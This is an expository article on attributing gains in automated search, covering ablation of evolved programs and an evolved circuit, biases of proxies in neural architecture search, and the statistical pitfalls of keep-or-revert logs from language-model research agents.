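In another test, they took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned only the constants, using 24 evaluations of Bayesian optimization for each program. Tuning matched or beat the best score from the full run on 13 of the 15 programs for which they report the comparison. On one geometry problem, tuning reached 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full evolutionary run. Any new structure the search added later was evidently not needed to reach those scores.

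A single overall score also gives the language model little help in choosing its next edit. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) tested feedback on individual components in programs that use a language model to reorder search results. With this feedback, the search for programs was faster and more consistent, and it found better ones.

### A circuit with disconnected cells that mattered

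Deleting everything that looks inert isn't safe, either. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a counterexample, a circuit that evolved on a real chip. The chip was a grid of cells whose functions and connections could be changed by software. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, using a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and no clock. For each trial, a computer loaded a candidate onto the chip and measured its output. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

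Thompson first traced the connections and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. A program then picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. Repeating this step, with some checks by hand, left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of these were cells that the tracing had ruled out. Holding one of them fixed severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though its output went to no other cell. (Other signals did pass through it.) Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Intervening on the physical chip captures any effects through these routes, which a wiring diagram omits.

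Even direct tests missed some effects. Fixing a single cell in the top-left corner could make too small a difference for the program to detect, but fixing all such cells had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to check these cells by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. Moving it to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder.

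Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, found an evolved edit that repeats a write to a memory location no later code uses. They couldn't explain why this seemingly redundant write made the program 1% faster on one type of GPU, when it might be expected to slow the program down.

### Ways of removing parts

Thompson's test is a kind of *ablation*, which means removing or reverting part of a configuration and measuring the change in the objective. The simplest version removes one part at a time from the winner. This can be misleading when two parts do much the same job. Suppose that each of two parts adds 10 points to the default on its own, but the two together add only 12:

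| Measurement | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the first part, then the second | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Add the second part, then the first | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Remove each part separately from the winner | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Removing each part separately makes both look minor, but someone who deleted both for that reason would lose all 12 points. Adding the parts one at a time accounts for the full gain, but credits most of it to whichever part is added first. (The Shapley value would credit each part with 6 points.) Parts that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. If neither part did anything alone, removing either would lose all 12 points, and the two losses would add up to twice the actual gain.

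Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, turn the default configuration into the winning one by changing one setting at a time. At each step, their procedure tries changing each remaining setting to its winning value and keeps the change that gives the best result. If $p$ settings differ, it tests up to $p(p+1)/2$ configurations, or 231 for 21 settings. Dropping clearly inferior candidates early reduced the computing time for one analysis from about five days to just over one.

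That analysis concerned SPEAR, a program for solving logic problems. An automated tuner had changed 21 of its 26 settings. One of these, the rule for choosing which variable to assign next, accounted for 99.92% of the improvement on new problems. Changing four settings gave a slightly better result than changing all 21. In all five cases that Fawcett and Hoos studied, at most four settings accounted for more than 95% of the improvement.

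The 99.92% figure depends heavily on the performance measure, which was average running time, with any problem that SPEAR failed to solve within 300 seconds counted as taking 3,000. Tuning cut this average from 570 seconds to 1.3, while the median time rose slightly, from 0.50 seconds to 0.53. The improvement therefore came mostly from avoiding failures. A setting that made every successful run 10% faster would hardly show up in this measure.

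The path also depends on the order of the changes, because the procedure takes the best single step each time and never reverses it. Fawcett and Hoos therefore run it in both directions. The backward run starts from the winner and, at each step, reverts the setting whose removal lowers the score least. In the example with two substitutes, adding the first part raises the score by 10 points and adding the second raises it by 2, while on the backward path the first removal lowers it by 2 and the second by 10. Comparing the two paths shows that the parts overlap.

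Liou and colleagues analysed an evolved DNA sequence alignment program with 1,394 edits, which ran 28.9% faster than the hand-tuned original. They went through the edits in turn and dropped each one that contributed less than 1%, given the edits they had already dropped. If two edits were substitutes, this kept one of them, because dropping the first gave the second its full effect. Only 17 edits remained, and the program was still 28% faster than the original. They needed to check the total because 1,377 losses of under 1% each could have added up to a large one, as the small effects did in Thompson's circuit.

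Of the 17 edits, five had about the same effect alone as in combination. The other 12 depended on one another, so Liou and colleagues tested all 4,096 combinations of them. They warn that this approach won't scale much beyond 20 edits. In the most valuable group of four, two edits made the program fail without a third, and the fourth needed the other three. Removing that third edit from the winning program would therefore break it, although the original program worked without the edit.

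Ablation results also apply only to the conditions tested. In a simulation of a virus spreading through the lungs, the search deleted checks that stopped the program from reading beyond the edge of its grid. This made the program about 20% faster, and it passed its tests on a small grid but crashed on a larger one. Liou and colleagues made the change safe by surrounding the grid with zeros, which still left a 14% improvement.

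### An evolved algorithm and a simpler version

Removing parts can also lead to a better algorithm than the one the search returned. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to counterfactual regret minimization, a method of finding strategies for games with hidden information, such as poker. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites code, building on the versions that score well.

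The method plays a game against itself for many rounds. After each round, it calculates the *regret* for each action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions with high accumulated regret more often. Its output is an average of the strategies from all rounds. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the code that accumulates regret, turns it into a strategy, and averages the strategies.

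The objective was *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply, so lower is better. AlphaEvolve used four training games, and the researchers tested the result on 14 others. The algorithms had no randomness, and the researchers calculated exploitability exactly by going through every possible sequence of play in each game. The comparisons therefore have none of the noise that complicates ablations of trained models. The evolved algorithm had lower exploitability than every established method on 15 of the 18 games.

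Li and colleagues removed five of its parts, one at a time:

- The *warm start* leaves the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average strategy.
- *Asymmetric discounting* shrinks accumulated negative regret much faster than positive regret, so an action that once did badly can soon come back into use.
- *Optimistic prediction* gives extra weight to the latest regrets and favours the leading actions more strongly.
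- *Volatility tracking* adjusts the discounting according to how large recent regrets have been.
- *Regret boosting* multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1.

For each game, they compared the exploitability of the evolved algorithm, $E_{\text{evolved}}$, with that of the changed version, $E_{\text{changed}}$:

$$s = \log_{10} E_{\text{evolved}} - \log_{10} E_{\text{changed}}$$

A score of −1 means that the change made exploitability ten times as high, and +1 means that the change cut it to a tenth. The combined score is the average across games after dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores. With four training games, this average covers only two of them.

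The last row of the table shows a simplified algorithm that the researchers built around the first three parts. The multiples are the average scores converted back into ratios of exploitability.

| Change | Training score | Exploitability, training games | Test score | Exploitability, test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove warm start | −5.256 | 180,000 times | −2.003 | 101 times |
| Remove asymmetric discounting | −4.192 | 16,000 times | −1.065 | 12 times |
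| Remove optimistic prediction | −7.029 | 11 million times | −0.905 | 8 times |
| Remove regret boosting | −0.954 | 9 times | −0.204 | 1.6 times |
| Remove volatility tracking | −0.842 | 7 times | −0.029 | 1.07 times |
| Use simplified algorithm | −0.802 | 6 times | +0.119 | 0.76 times |

The search had found real mechanisms, since removing any one of the first three parts made exploitability on the unfamiliar test games at least eight times as high. Removing either of the other two made exploitability seven to nine times as high on the training games, so an engineer who tested only on those games would probably have kept both. On the test games, volatility tracking made little difference. Li and colleagues also call the effect of regret boosting marginal, but removing it raised exploitability by 60%, which seems small only compared with the first three rows.

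Removing either of these parts made the test results worse, yet the simplified algorithm, which has neither, did better than the original. Li and colleagues attribute this to close coupling between the parts. For example, if one part makes a quantity 10% too high and another makes it 10% too low, removing only one leaves an error, but removing both does little harm. A search that tunes all the parts together can easily produce such pairs.

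The comparison doesn't show that the explanation is correct, because the simplified algorithm differs from the original in other ways. The published code for the original includes a lower limit on accumulated regret and three adjustments to the weight of each round in the average strategy. Each adjustment depends on the largest regret in the round. If that regret is 1 in round 1,000, the adjustments multiply the round's weight by about 178, 1.22 and 0.5, so the third partly cancels the other two. The simplified algorithm has none of these features and weights each round by the square of the round number.

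According to the paper's descriptions, none of the five single removals changed these features. The better test score could therefore come from dropping them, from dropping volatility tracking and regret boosting together, or from some combination. Removing only volatility tracking and regret boosting would help separate these explanations. The simplification dropped six parts, counting the lower limit and each of the three adjustments separately, so there are 64 possible combinations. The algorithms have no randomness, so each combination would need only one run per game.

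The test games weren't a completely independent check, either. Li and colleagues used results on them to decide which parts were secondary, then evaluated the simplified algorithm on the same games. Using the test results probably made little difference to their choice, since the same two parts had the smallest effects on the training games. But 11 of the 14 test games came from the same families as the training games. All the results also come from a single AlphaEvolve run, and another run might have found different mechanisms.

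Li and colleagues recommend using such searches to propose mechanisms, which people then test and simplify. Their second evolved algorithm, which builds up a collection of strategies and calculates how to mix them, shows why the testing matters. AlphaEvolve gave it one procedure for mixing strategies during training and another for the final evaluation. Using the training procedure for both reduced exploitability by about 40% on the training games and 5% on the test games. By this measure, the search had kept a part that made the algorithm worse even on the games it was optimizing for. However, AlphaEvolve chose its winner by plain average exploitability, which a single difficult game can dominate, so the separate procedure may have improved that average.

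## What architecture search reveals about architectures

Programs that design neural networks can rarely score each candidate exactly, as AlphaEvolve could with algorithms, because the score that matters is accuracy after full training, and training one network can take days. They usually rank candidates by a faster measurement, called a *proxy*, so the networks they return may share features that improve the proxy without improving final accuracy.

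### Cells and proxies

Neural architecture search usually designs a small block of operations, called a cell, and stacks copies of it to build the network. The most influential space of cells comes from the search method DARTS. Each cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes. Every node applies one of seven operations to each of two earlier results and adds the outputs. The operations include convolutions, which pass a small filter over the image; pooling, which summarizes small patches; and a skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged. The search chooses a normal cell, which fills most of the network, and a reduction cell, which appears twice and shrinks the image. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible cells of each kind at about $10^9$, which makes about $10^{18}$ combinations.

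The first searches trained every candidate fully and needed thousands of GPU-days. Later ones mostly train candidates only briefly or use weight sharing. With weight sharing, a program trains one large network, the super-net, that contains every candidate. To score a candidate, it switches off the rest of the super-net and measures accuracy with the weights already there. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the whole search then takes about as much computation as training a single network.

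### How a proxy shapes the winners

Suppose half of all cells share a feature that raises the proxy score by one standard deviation but has no effect on final accuracy. If the search keeps the top 1% of cells by proxy score, about 95% of them will have the feature. Someone comparing the selected cells would probably conclude that the feature was essential.

In *To Share or Not To Share*, Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020) looked for such biases in weight sharing. They took the true accuracies from *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019), which lists results for all 423,000 cells in one search space. Each cell was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They divided the space by how many nodes feed directly into a cell's output, and compared weight sharing with random search given the same computing time. The last column shows the results when the search fully trained only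 its top-ranked cell.

| Nodes feeding the output | Rank correlation of proxy and true accuracy | Feature that the super-net overrated | Accuracy compared with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.64 | 3×3 convolution on the first node | 0.68 points lower |
| One | 0.68 | Direct link from the cell's input to its output | 1.37 points higher |

The correlations are nearly the same, but one bias helped its search and the other hurt. Cells with the direct link were better on average, so overrating them helped. Cells with a 3×3 convolution on the first node included a few of the best but had poor accuracy on average. A list of features common to the top-ranked cells would not have shown which bias helped.

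A proxy may also rank the architectures chosen by a search less reliably than random ones. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared rankings after short and longer training. The correlation was 0.90 among 20 random architectures and 0.73 among 20 chosen by the search program. The difference could be chance with groups this small, but it would be expected if the chosen architectures are more alike than the random ones.

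Newer proxies often skip training and score a network from one or a few passes of data through its untrained weights. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) reports that many of these proxies largely track the number of parameters, and that none robustly beats a parameter count across different kinds of search space. A search that uses a proxy that tracks size will tend to return large networks, regardless of what else makes a network accurate. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) likewise found no proxy that performs best in all situations, and notes that training-free searches do worse in larger spaces.

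Language models can now also run the search. *LM-Searcher* (2025), for example, encodes architectures as numbers so that one model can search in several domains. This changes how the program proposes candidates, but if a proxy still scores them, the winners can reflect its biases.

### Wide, shallow cells

Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined cells from five popular searches and found that they tended to be wide and shallow. Most nodes in such a cell take their data directly from the cell's inputs, so the longest path through the cell is short.

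To find out why, they kept each cell's operations and rewired its connections at random, making 13 variants of each. The wide, shallow originals trained faster and more steadily than the variants. Replacing the operations while keeping the wiring had almost no effect on training speed. Most of these searches judged candidates long before training had finished, so architectures that learned quickly had an advantage.

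Shu and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason, for simplified cells without nonlinear operations. In the widest cell, node $i$ computes $W_i x$ from the input $x$. In the narrowest, it computes $W_i W_{i-1} \cdots W_1 x$, so a change to one set of weights passes through all the others. Their bound on how sharply the gradient can change is larger for the narrow cell by the factor

$$\prod_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda_j$$

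where $\lambda_j$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_j$. If each eigenvalue is 2, the factor for the fourth node is 8. Sharper changes generally call for smaller, slower steps.

Faster training doesn't guarantee a better final network. Shu and colleagues tested this by rewiring all five cells into the widest, shallowest form their search spaces allowed and training them to the end. The rewiring changed the number of parameters by at most 2%.

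| Dataset | Cells that got worse | Average change in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 5 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0 of 5 | −0.39 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 5 of 5 | +0.55 |

The CIFAR-10 changes are about the size of the differences between random seeds. On the other two datasets, all five cells improved on one and got worse on the other. So this wiring may well affect final accuracy, but how often it appears in winning cells doesn't show that it helps. All the rewired cells also used the wiring of one searched cell, and other equally wide and shallow patterns might do better or worse.

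Shu and colleagues also report that, for every cell except AmoebaNet's, some of the random variants were more accurate than the original. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if an original and its 13 variants were all equally good, at least one variant would beat the original by chance 13 times out of 14.

The shape of the best cell found can change with the search procedure. *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization* (2020) modified the DARTS search, and the longest path in its best cell had four connections. The longest path had three connections in the original DARTS cell and two in a cell from ENAS, a weight-sharing method.

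### Which parts of a searched cell matter

Wan and colleagues asked which of the choices in a good cell affect accuracy. They began with a public collection of more than 50,000 trained networks from the DARTS space, found by random sampling and more than ten search methods, and studied the top 5%. For each operation in a cell $\alpha$, they considered every neighbouring cell $\alpha_m$ that differed only in the type of that operation or in one end of its connection. The operation's importance is the average change in accuracy $y$:

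$$\mathrm{OI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} y(\alpha_m) - y(\alpha)$$

Training all the neighbours would have taken too much computation, so a surrogate model predicted their accuracies. Only a fraction of the operations had an importance of more than 0.1 percentage points in either direction, which is about the size of the noise between training runs.

As with evolved programs, changing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other. Wan and colleagues also disabled operations cumulatively in 30 of the networks, each with 16 operations across its two cells, and retrained the networks from scratch. On average, they could disable about five of the least important operations before the sixth caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Disabling the two most important reduced accuracy as much as disabling almost half of the 16, starting with the least important.

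The reduction cell turned out to matter little, partly because a network has only two reduction cells. In another 30 networks, replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference to accuracy, while replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduction cell lowered it. Still, searching for a separate reduction cell multiplies the number of possible architectures by a billion.

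The important parts followed a simple pattern. Residual links, in which a skip connection carries a cell's input around another operation, appeared in 98.5% of the top networks and about half of randomly sampled ones. Most of the top networks' other operations were separable convolutions, which need less computation than standard ones. Both features were already common in networks designed by hand.

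A feature's frequency among the winning architectures can mislead, so Wan and colleagues' next experiment provides stronger evidence. They generated 100 random architectures that all included the residual link and used only separable convolutions for everything else. The surrogate predicted an average error of 5.24% for these architectures, and fewer than 1% of the networks in the original collection did better than that. To check the surrogate's predictions, they trained 30 of the 100, and the real errors were also tightly grouped.

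Two of these random architectures, enlarged and trained for longer, had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine published architectures retrained in the same way had errors from 2.27% to 2.92%. Editing those nine to follow the rules improved six and made the other three worse by at most 0.04 percentage points. The two rules are evidently enough for good results in this space, but Wan and colleagues accept that good architectures of other kinds could exist.

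### What random baselines imply

If so few choices matter, random search should do well, and by 2019 there was evidence that it did. Some earlier papers had compared their methods with only eight random architectures, or even one. Li and Talwalkar tested random search more fairly, stopping weak candidates early so that it could try more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days. On CIFAR-10 its error was 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS. On a language-modelling task its perplexity (lower is better) was 56.4, compared with 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS.

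They also found that even fairly long training can rank architectures incorrectly. After 300 passes through the data, the best architectures from four searches had validation perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0. After 3,600 passes, their test perplexities ranged from 55.5 to 56.5. One architecture had dropped from a tie for second place to last, and another had risen from last to second.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods on five datasets. The baseline was the average random architecture from each method's own search space, which is easier to beat than the best of many random architectures. The searched architectures beat this average in 27 of the 40 comparisons and fell below it in the other 13.

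Researchers fully trained 214 random cells from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. In a separate test with 32 cells, changing only the random seed moved accuracy by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is roughly normal, seeds account for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 cells. Retraining with a second seed also reversed the accuracy ranking of about a quarter of all pairs of cells.

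The training procedure made a difference of more than three points, while the best search method improved on the average random cell by only 0.69 points on CIFAR-10. Researchers who introduce a new cell together with a better training procedure can easily credit the cell with the whole gain.

Architecture still matters. People had designed the DARTS space so that almost any cell in it works, and they also chose the number of cells in the stack, which had a much larger effect than the choice of cell. A winning cell from this space is one of a great many that perform about as well, so most of its details need no explanation.

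### Comparing populations of networks

Some researchers mainly wanted to learn design rules, with a good network as a by-product. Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, began by showing why comparing the best network from each of two spaces can mislead. They repeatedly drew sets of 100 and 1,000 networks from the same space. The larger set had the lower minimum error 90% of the time, because it had more chances to include a network with low error.

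Their alternative was to compare all the errors. For $n$ networks with errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the *empirical distribution function* gives the fraction with an error below $e$:

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i < e]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the networks in one space have errors under 8%, and only 15% do in another, good networks are much easier to find in the first. For the two sets from the same space, the largest vertical gap between the curves was 0.079, well within the range expected by chance. The researchers drew smaller samples from 25,000 trained networks and found that 100 networks gave a reasonable curve and 1,000 gave a precise one.

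Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so a space that contains more of them can look better designed. The 2019 study corrected for this by reweighting the networks so that each range of sizes counted equally.

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) used these curves to derive rules. Their networks had four stages with four settings each: the number of blocks, their width, how much each block narrows in the middle (the bottleneck ratio), and the size of the groups in which it processes its channels. They sampled 500 networks at a time, all needing similar amounts of computation, and trained each for ten passes through the ImageNet photographs. Then they added a rule and compared the new curve with the old one.

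| Added rule | Settings left to choose | Effect on the errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – |
| Same bottleneck ratio in every stage | 13 | Almost none |
| Same group size in every stage | 10 | Almost none |
| Width never falls from one stage to the next | 10 | Clearly better |
| Number of blocks never falls | 10 | Better |
| Widths follow a straight line, rounded into steps | 6 | Better on average, with the best networks kept |

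Because the other settings vary freely, each comparison measures a rule's overall effect across the space. Two curves can match even if the rule affects individual networks, since gains in some could cancel losses in others. But simpler spaces made some effects easier to see. The researchers could find no trend when each stage had its own bottleneck ratio, but once all stages shared one ratio, low values were clearly best.

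Ten passes of training also stood in for full training, so these rules could have favoured networks that learn quickly. To check, the researchers compared the first, fifth and sixth spaces in the table again with longer training, larger networks, a fifth stage and other types of block, and the order was the same each time. This supports the rules taken together but doesn't test each one separately.

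Five hundred of these short runs take only about as much computation as five full training runs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The sampling led to findings that contradicted common practice. For example, the best networks had about 20 blocks regardless of how much computation they used, whereas designers usually made larger networks deeper.

### Tables of every architecture

A table such as the one by Ying and colleagues makes sampling unnecessary. They trained each of its 423,000 cells three times at each of four training lengths. These more than five million runs took over 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. Anyone can now simulate a search by looking up results, then compare what the search's record suggests with the results for all the cells, as Pourchot and colleagues did for weight sharing.

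Replacing a 3×3 convolution with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, lowers accuracy by 1.99 points on average across the search space. Yet some of the best cells contain max-pooling, so looking only at those cells could mislead a reader about its average effect. These facts don't establish whether a particular one of the best cells needs its max-pooling operation. A reader can check by looking up the same cell with a convolution in that position, if the table includes it.

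The best cell averaged 94.32%, and 11 others were statistically indistinguishable from it. A search could return any of the 12, so the details people then tried to explain would depend largely on luck.

The table also limits what one can conclude from the strong random baselines. In 500 simulated runs of each method, the three best optimizers matched random search's final result in about a fifth of the time and kept improving, while TPE did no better than random search. Search can therefore be worthwhile even if the best architectures it finds reveal little about how each choice affects the outcome.

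These tables cover only small spaces. This one allows three operations, at most seven nodes and nine connections, one dataset and one set of training settings. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers 15,625 cells on three datasets, so researchers can use it to check whether the effect of an operation carries over from one dataset to another. The effect of the wiring in Shu and colleagues' cells did not. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), only 6,466 of the 15,625 architectures are unique. The rest are the same networks described differently, so some changes to a cell have no effect on what the network computes.

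## Language-model agents that run the experiments

Researchers can tabulate every architecture only when the choices are few and fixed. A language-model agent that can rewrite any line of the training code has no fixed list of choices. Its record is a chain of edits, each tested against the version before it, so the measured effect of an edit may not hold for other versions of the code.

### The keep-or-revert loop

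Autoresearch, the Karpathy repository behind the earlier benchmark, uses a simple form of this process. *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, an online lesson, lists the steps that the agent repeats indefinitely:

1. Edit the training code and save the new version in Git, a version-control system.
2. Train the model for five minutes.
3. Read the validation loss from the output. If the run crashed, try to fix it or move on.
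4. Add a row with the result to a log.
5. Keep the edit if the loss improved. Otherwise, reset the code to the last version kept.

Each row compares one edit with one version of the code, usually on the strength of a single run. Let $c_0$ be the starting code, $c_k$ the code after the $k$-th kept edit, and $y$ the measured loss. The log credits that edit with a gain of

$$g_k = y(c_{k-1}) - y(c_k)$$

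After $K$ kept edits, these gains always add up to the total improvement, because the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = y(c_0) - y(c_K)$$

The gains logged for each edit add up to the total improvement however strongly the edits interact, so the matching sum doesn't show that the edits contribute independently. When two edits overlap in effect, the one made first gets most of the credit, as in Fawcett and Hoos's ablation paths. Fawcett and Hoos check for this by running each path in both directions, but an agent's log covers only the forward direction.

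Luck alone can also fill a log with improvements. Suppose that none of 700 edits has any effect and the scores differ only by random noise. The loop keeps the $k$-th edit it tries if the result beats all $k$ earlier scores, including the starting one, and the chance of that is $1/(k+1)$. The expected number of kept edits is therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{700} \frac{1}{k+1} \approx 6.1$$

Later edits then have to beat a lucky score, so the loop may reject small improvements that are real. Rerunning each promising edit and the version it would replace, with new seeds for both, would prevent most of these mistakes.

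### Karpathy's two-day run

In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent work for two days on nanochat, a program for training small language models that he had already spent months tuning by hand. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 edits that improved training.

The agent worked on a model with 12 layers. Karpathy then applied all 20 edits to a model with 24 layers and measured how long it took to beat GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) defines this as the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined benchmark. According to the gu-log blog post *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%.

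This is good evidence that the edits work as a set. The agent didn't use the larger model to choose them, so lucky seeds on the smaller one can't explain the larger model's gain. nanochat calculates the width, learning-rate adjustments and other settings from the number of layers, which may help edits carry over between model sizes. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, cites the result as anecdotal evidence that agents can speed up AI research.

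A single time for the whole set isn't enough to determine the effect of each edit. Three edits might account for the entire 11%, while the others did nothing or slightly slowed the larger model. gu-log reports that the edits were additive, meaning that they didn't cancel each other out. They could still interact, and detecting that would require testing them separately and in combination.

The 680 or so rejected edits are even harder to interpret. An idea can fail because the agent implemented it badly, the learning rate didn't suit it, the seed was unlucky, or it slowed each training step, leaving fewer steps in the five minutes. All of these failures look the same in the log. If two edits help only in combination, the loop rejects both unless the agent happens to try them together.

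### How one log divided a 27-point gain

Safdar and Saadeldin published a much more detailed log in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). Their agent spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours developing an unusual image classifier, whose attention layers relate features of an image to one another instead of positions. The agent made one change at a time and followed the keep-or-revert rule.

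On CIFAR-10, the agent tried 63 changes and kept 23. Accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of almost 27 percentage points. Safdar and Saadeldin credit 21.41 of those points, or 79.5%, to the first change, which added a small feedforward network to each attention block. The log also contains two other tests of this component:

| Test of the feedforward networks | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
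|---|---|
| Add them to all three stages of the starting network | +21.41 |
| Add them only to the last stage of the starting network | +20.30 |
| Remove them after 14 further accepted changes | −1.07 |

The component accounts for about 80% of the total gain when measured by adding it first, and about 4% when measured by removing it later. Both figures can be right, because later changes may provide part of the same benefit and make the network less dependent on the feedforward layers. However, the agent probably did more than remove the layers. The variant's name in the log, "Deep pure CA", suggests that the agent also added depth to compensate.

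It is also unclear what the first change tested. The starting network had 1.72 million parameters and a later champion had 5.99 million. Feedforward layers add parameters, so some of the 21 points may come from the larger network rather than from this kind of layer. A fair comparison would have added the same number of parameters in another way.

Many of the other gains are within the range of noise. Fourteen of the 23 accepted changes gained less than 0.17 points, the standard deviation that Lourie and colleagues measured for the difference between two runs of an image classifier. The agent kept one change that gained 0.01 points, or one image in CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000, and discarded another that gained the same amount. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't repeat every accepted change with new seeds.

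An accepted change can be provisional, as the agent's changes to warmup length show. The agent shortened the warmup to five passes through the data and kept the change after a gain of 0.02 points. Nineteen experiments later, it doubled the warmup to ten passes and kept that change too, after a gain of 0.10 points. The best length may have changed after the agent raised the learning rate and redesigned the network, or both gains may have been noise.

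Three larger effects reversed when the project moved to CIFAR-100 and a network almost four times the size:

| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10 | Effect on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Switch on label smoothing, which softens the target labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Stop randomly skipping layers during training | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The dataset, network size and parts of the training procedure all changed together, so the log can't show which of them caused the reversals. The agent reused the old settings without checking them, and began retesting them only after a person told it to. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording with each finding the dataset, scale and training length at which it held.

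### Kept parts that hurt

Some edits that the loop keeps later turn out to be harmful. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which competed to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer (the update rule), its schedules, the initialization and some related settings, not the model or the data.

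Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. About 20 of the 60 steps it saved came from a pruning round, in which it removed components one at a time and found that some were slowing the training down. It also retuned some settings in that round, so part of the 20-step improvement may have come from the retuning.

A component may be in this position because it never helped and only had a lucky run when the agent first tried it, or because it stopped helping after later edits changed what it interacted with. The two agents' final recipes also differ. Claude Code switched off the components Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, while Codex kept both and reached the target in 2,950 steps.

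The agents also dropped ideas too early. They often tried a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate for it, and Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished its planned decline. Prime Intellect says, for example, that the agents may have prematurely abandoned Shampoo and SOAP, two related optimizers, in the first round. Both agents' final recipes use SOAP for some layers, so anyone who had taken the first round's log as evidence that SOAP doesn't help would have been misled.

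### Whether an agent's reasons are evidence

Agents usually write down why they expect an edit to work, which a Bayesian optimizer can't do. For example, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, one of Karpathy's 20 edits worked because the model's attention had been too diffuse without a multiplier, and the agent found good values for one. This explanation is plausible, but the training run tested only the edit. The multiplier also changes the gradients that reach the attention layers, and the model might have learned faster for that reason. Measuring how concentrated the attention was before and after the edit would test the explanation.

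Travis Smith, an independent researcher, tested whether such reasoning produces the gains people credit to it. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent had to follow an explicit version of the scientific method. It had to write a hypothesis and predict a range for the score before each experiment, then reconcile the prediction with the result. Its task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to.

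The system appeared to work very well. Its program scored 0.842 on a standard accuracy measure across 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for an established program, STREME. It also ran 11 times as fast as STREME. About a quarter of the versions the system evaluated improved on the best so far, which Smith first took as a sign that the hypotheses were guiding the search.

Smith then removed parts of the procedure and ran each version about ten times on a set of 15 artificial tasks. As a baseline, Smith used the expected best score from 15 independent attempts by the same language model.

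| Procedure | Average best score after 15 iterations |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| Without predictions | 0.843 |
| Without reconciling predictions and results | 0.854 |
| Without a running causal model of the problem | 0.849 |
| Without any of these steps | 0.846 |
| Only the problem, the scoring interface, the starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 separate attempts | 0.846 |

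The full procedure did worse than separate attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Seven of the ten versions of the loop did not beat separate attempts whose prompt omitted the scientific method. Only the version with the shortest prompt clearly beat both of Smith's sets of separate attempts.

The effects of the individual steps are less certain. Ten runs per version are only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.063 or more, and removing any single step in the table changed the score by less than that. Every removal is also compared with the same ten runs of the full procedure, whose scores varied more than any other version's. If those runs scored worse than usual by chance, every removal would look helpful. That would also explain why removing any one step seems to help about as much as removing them all.

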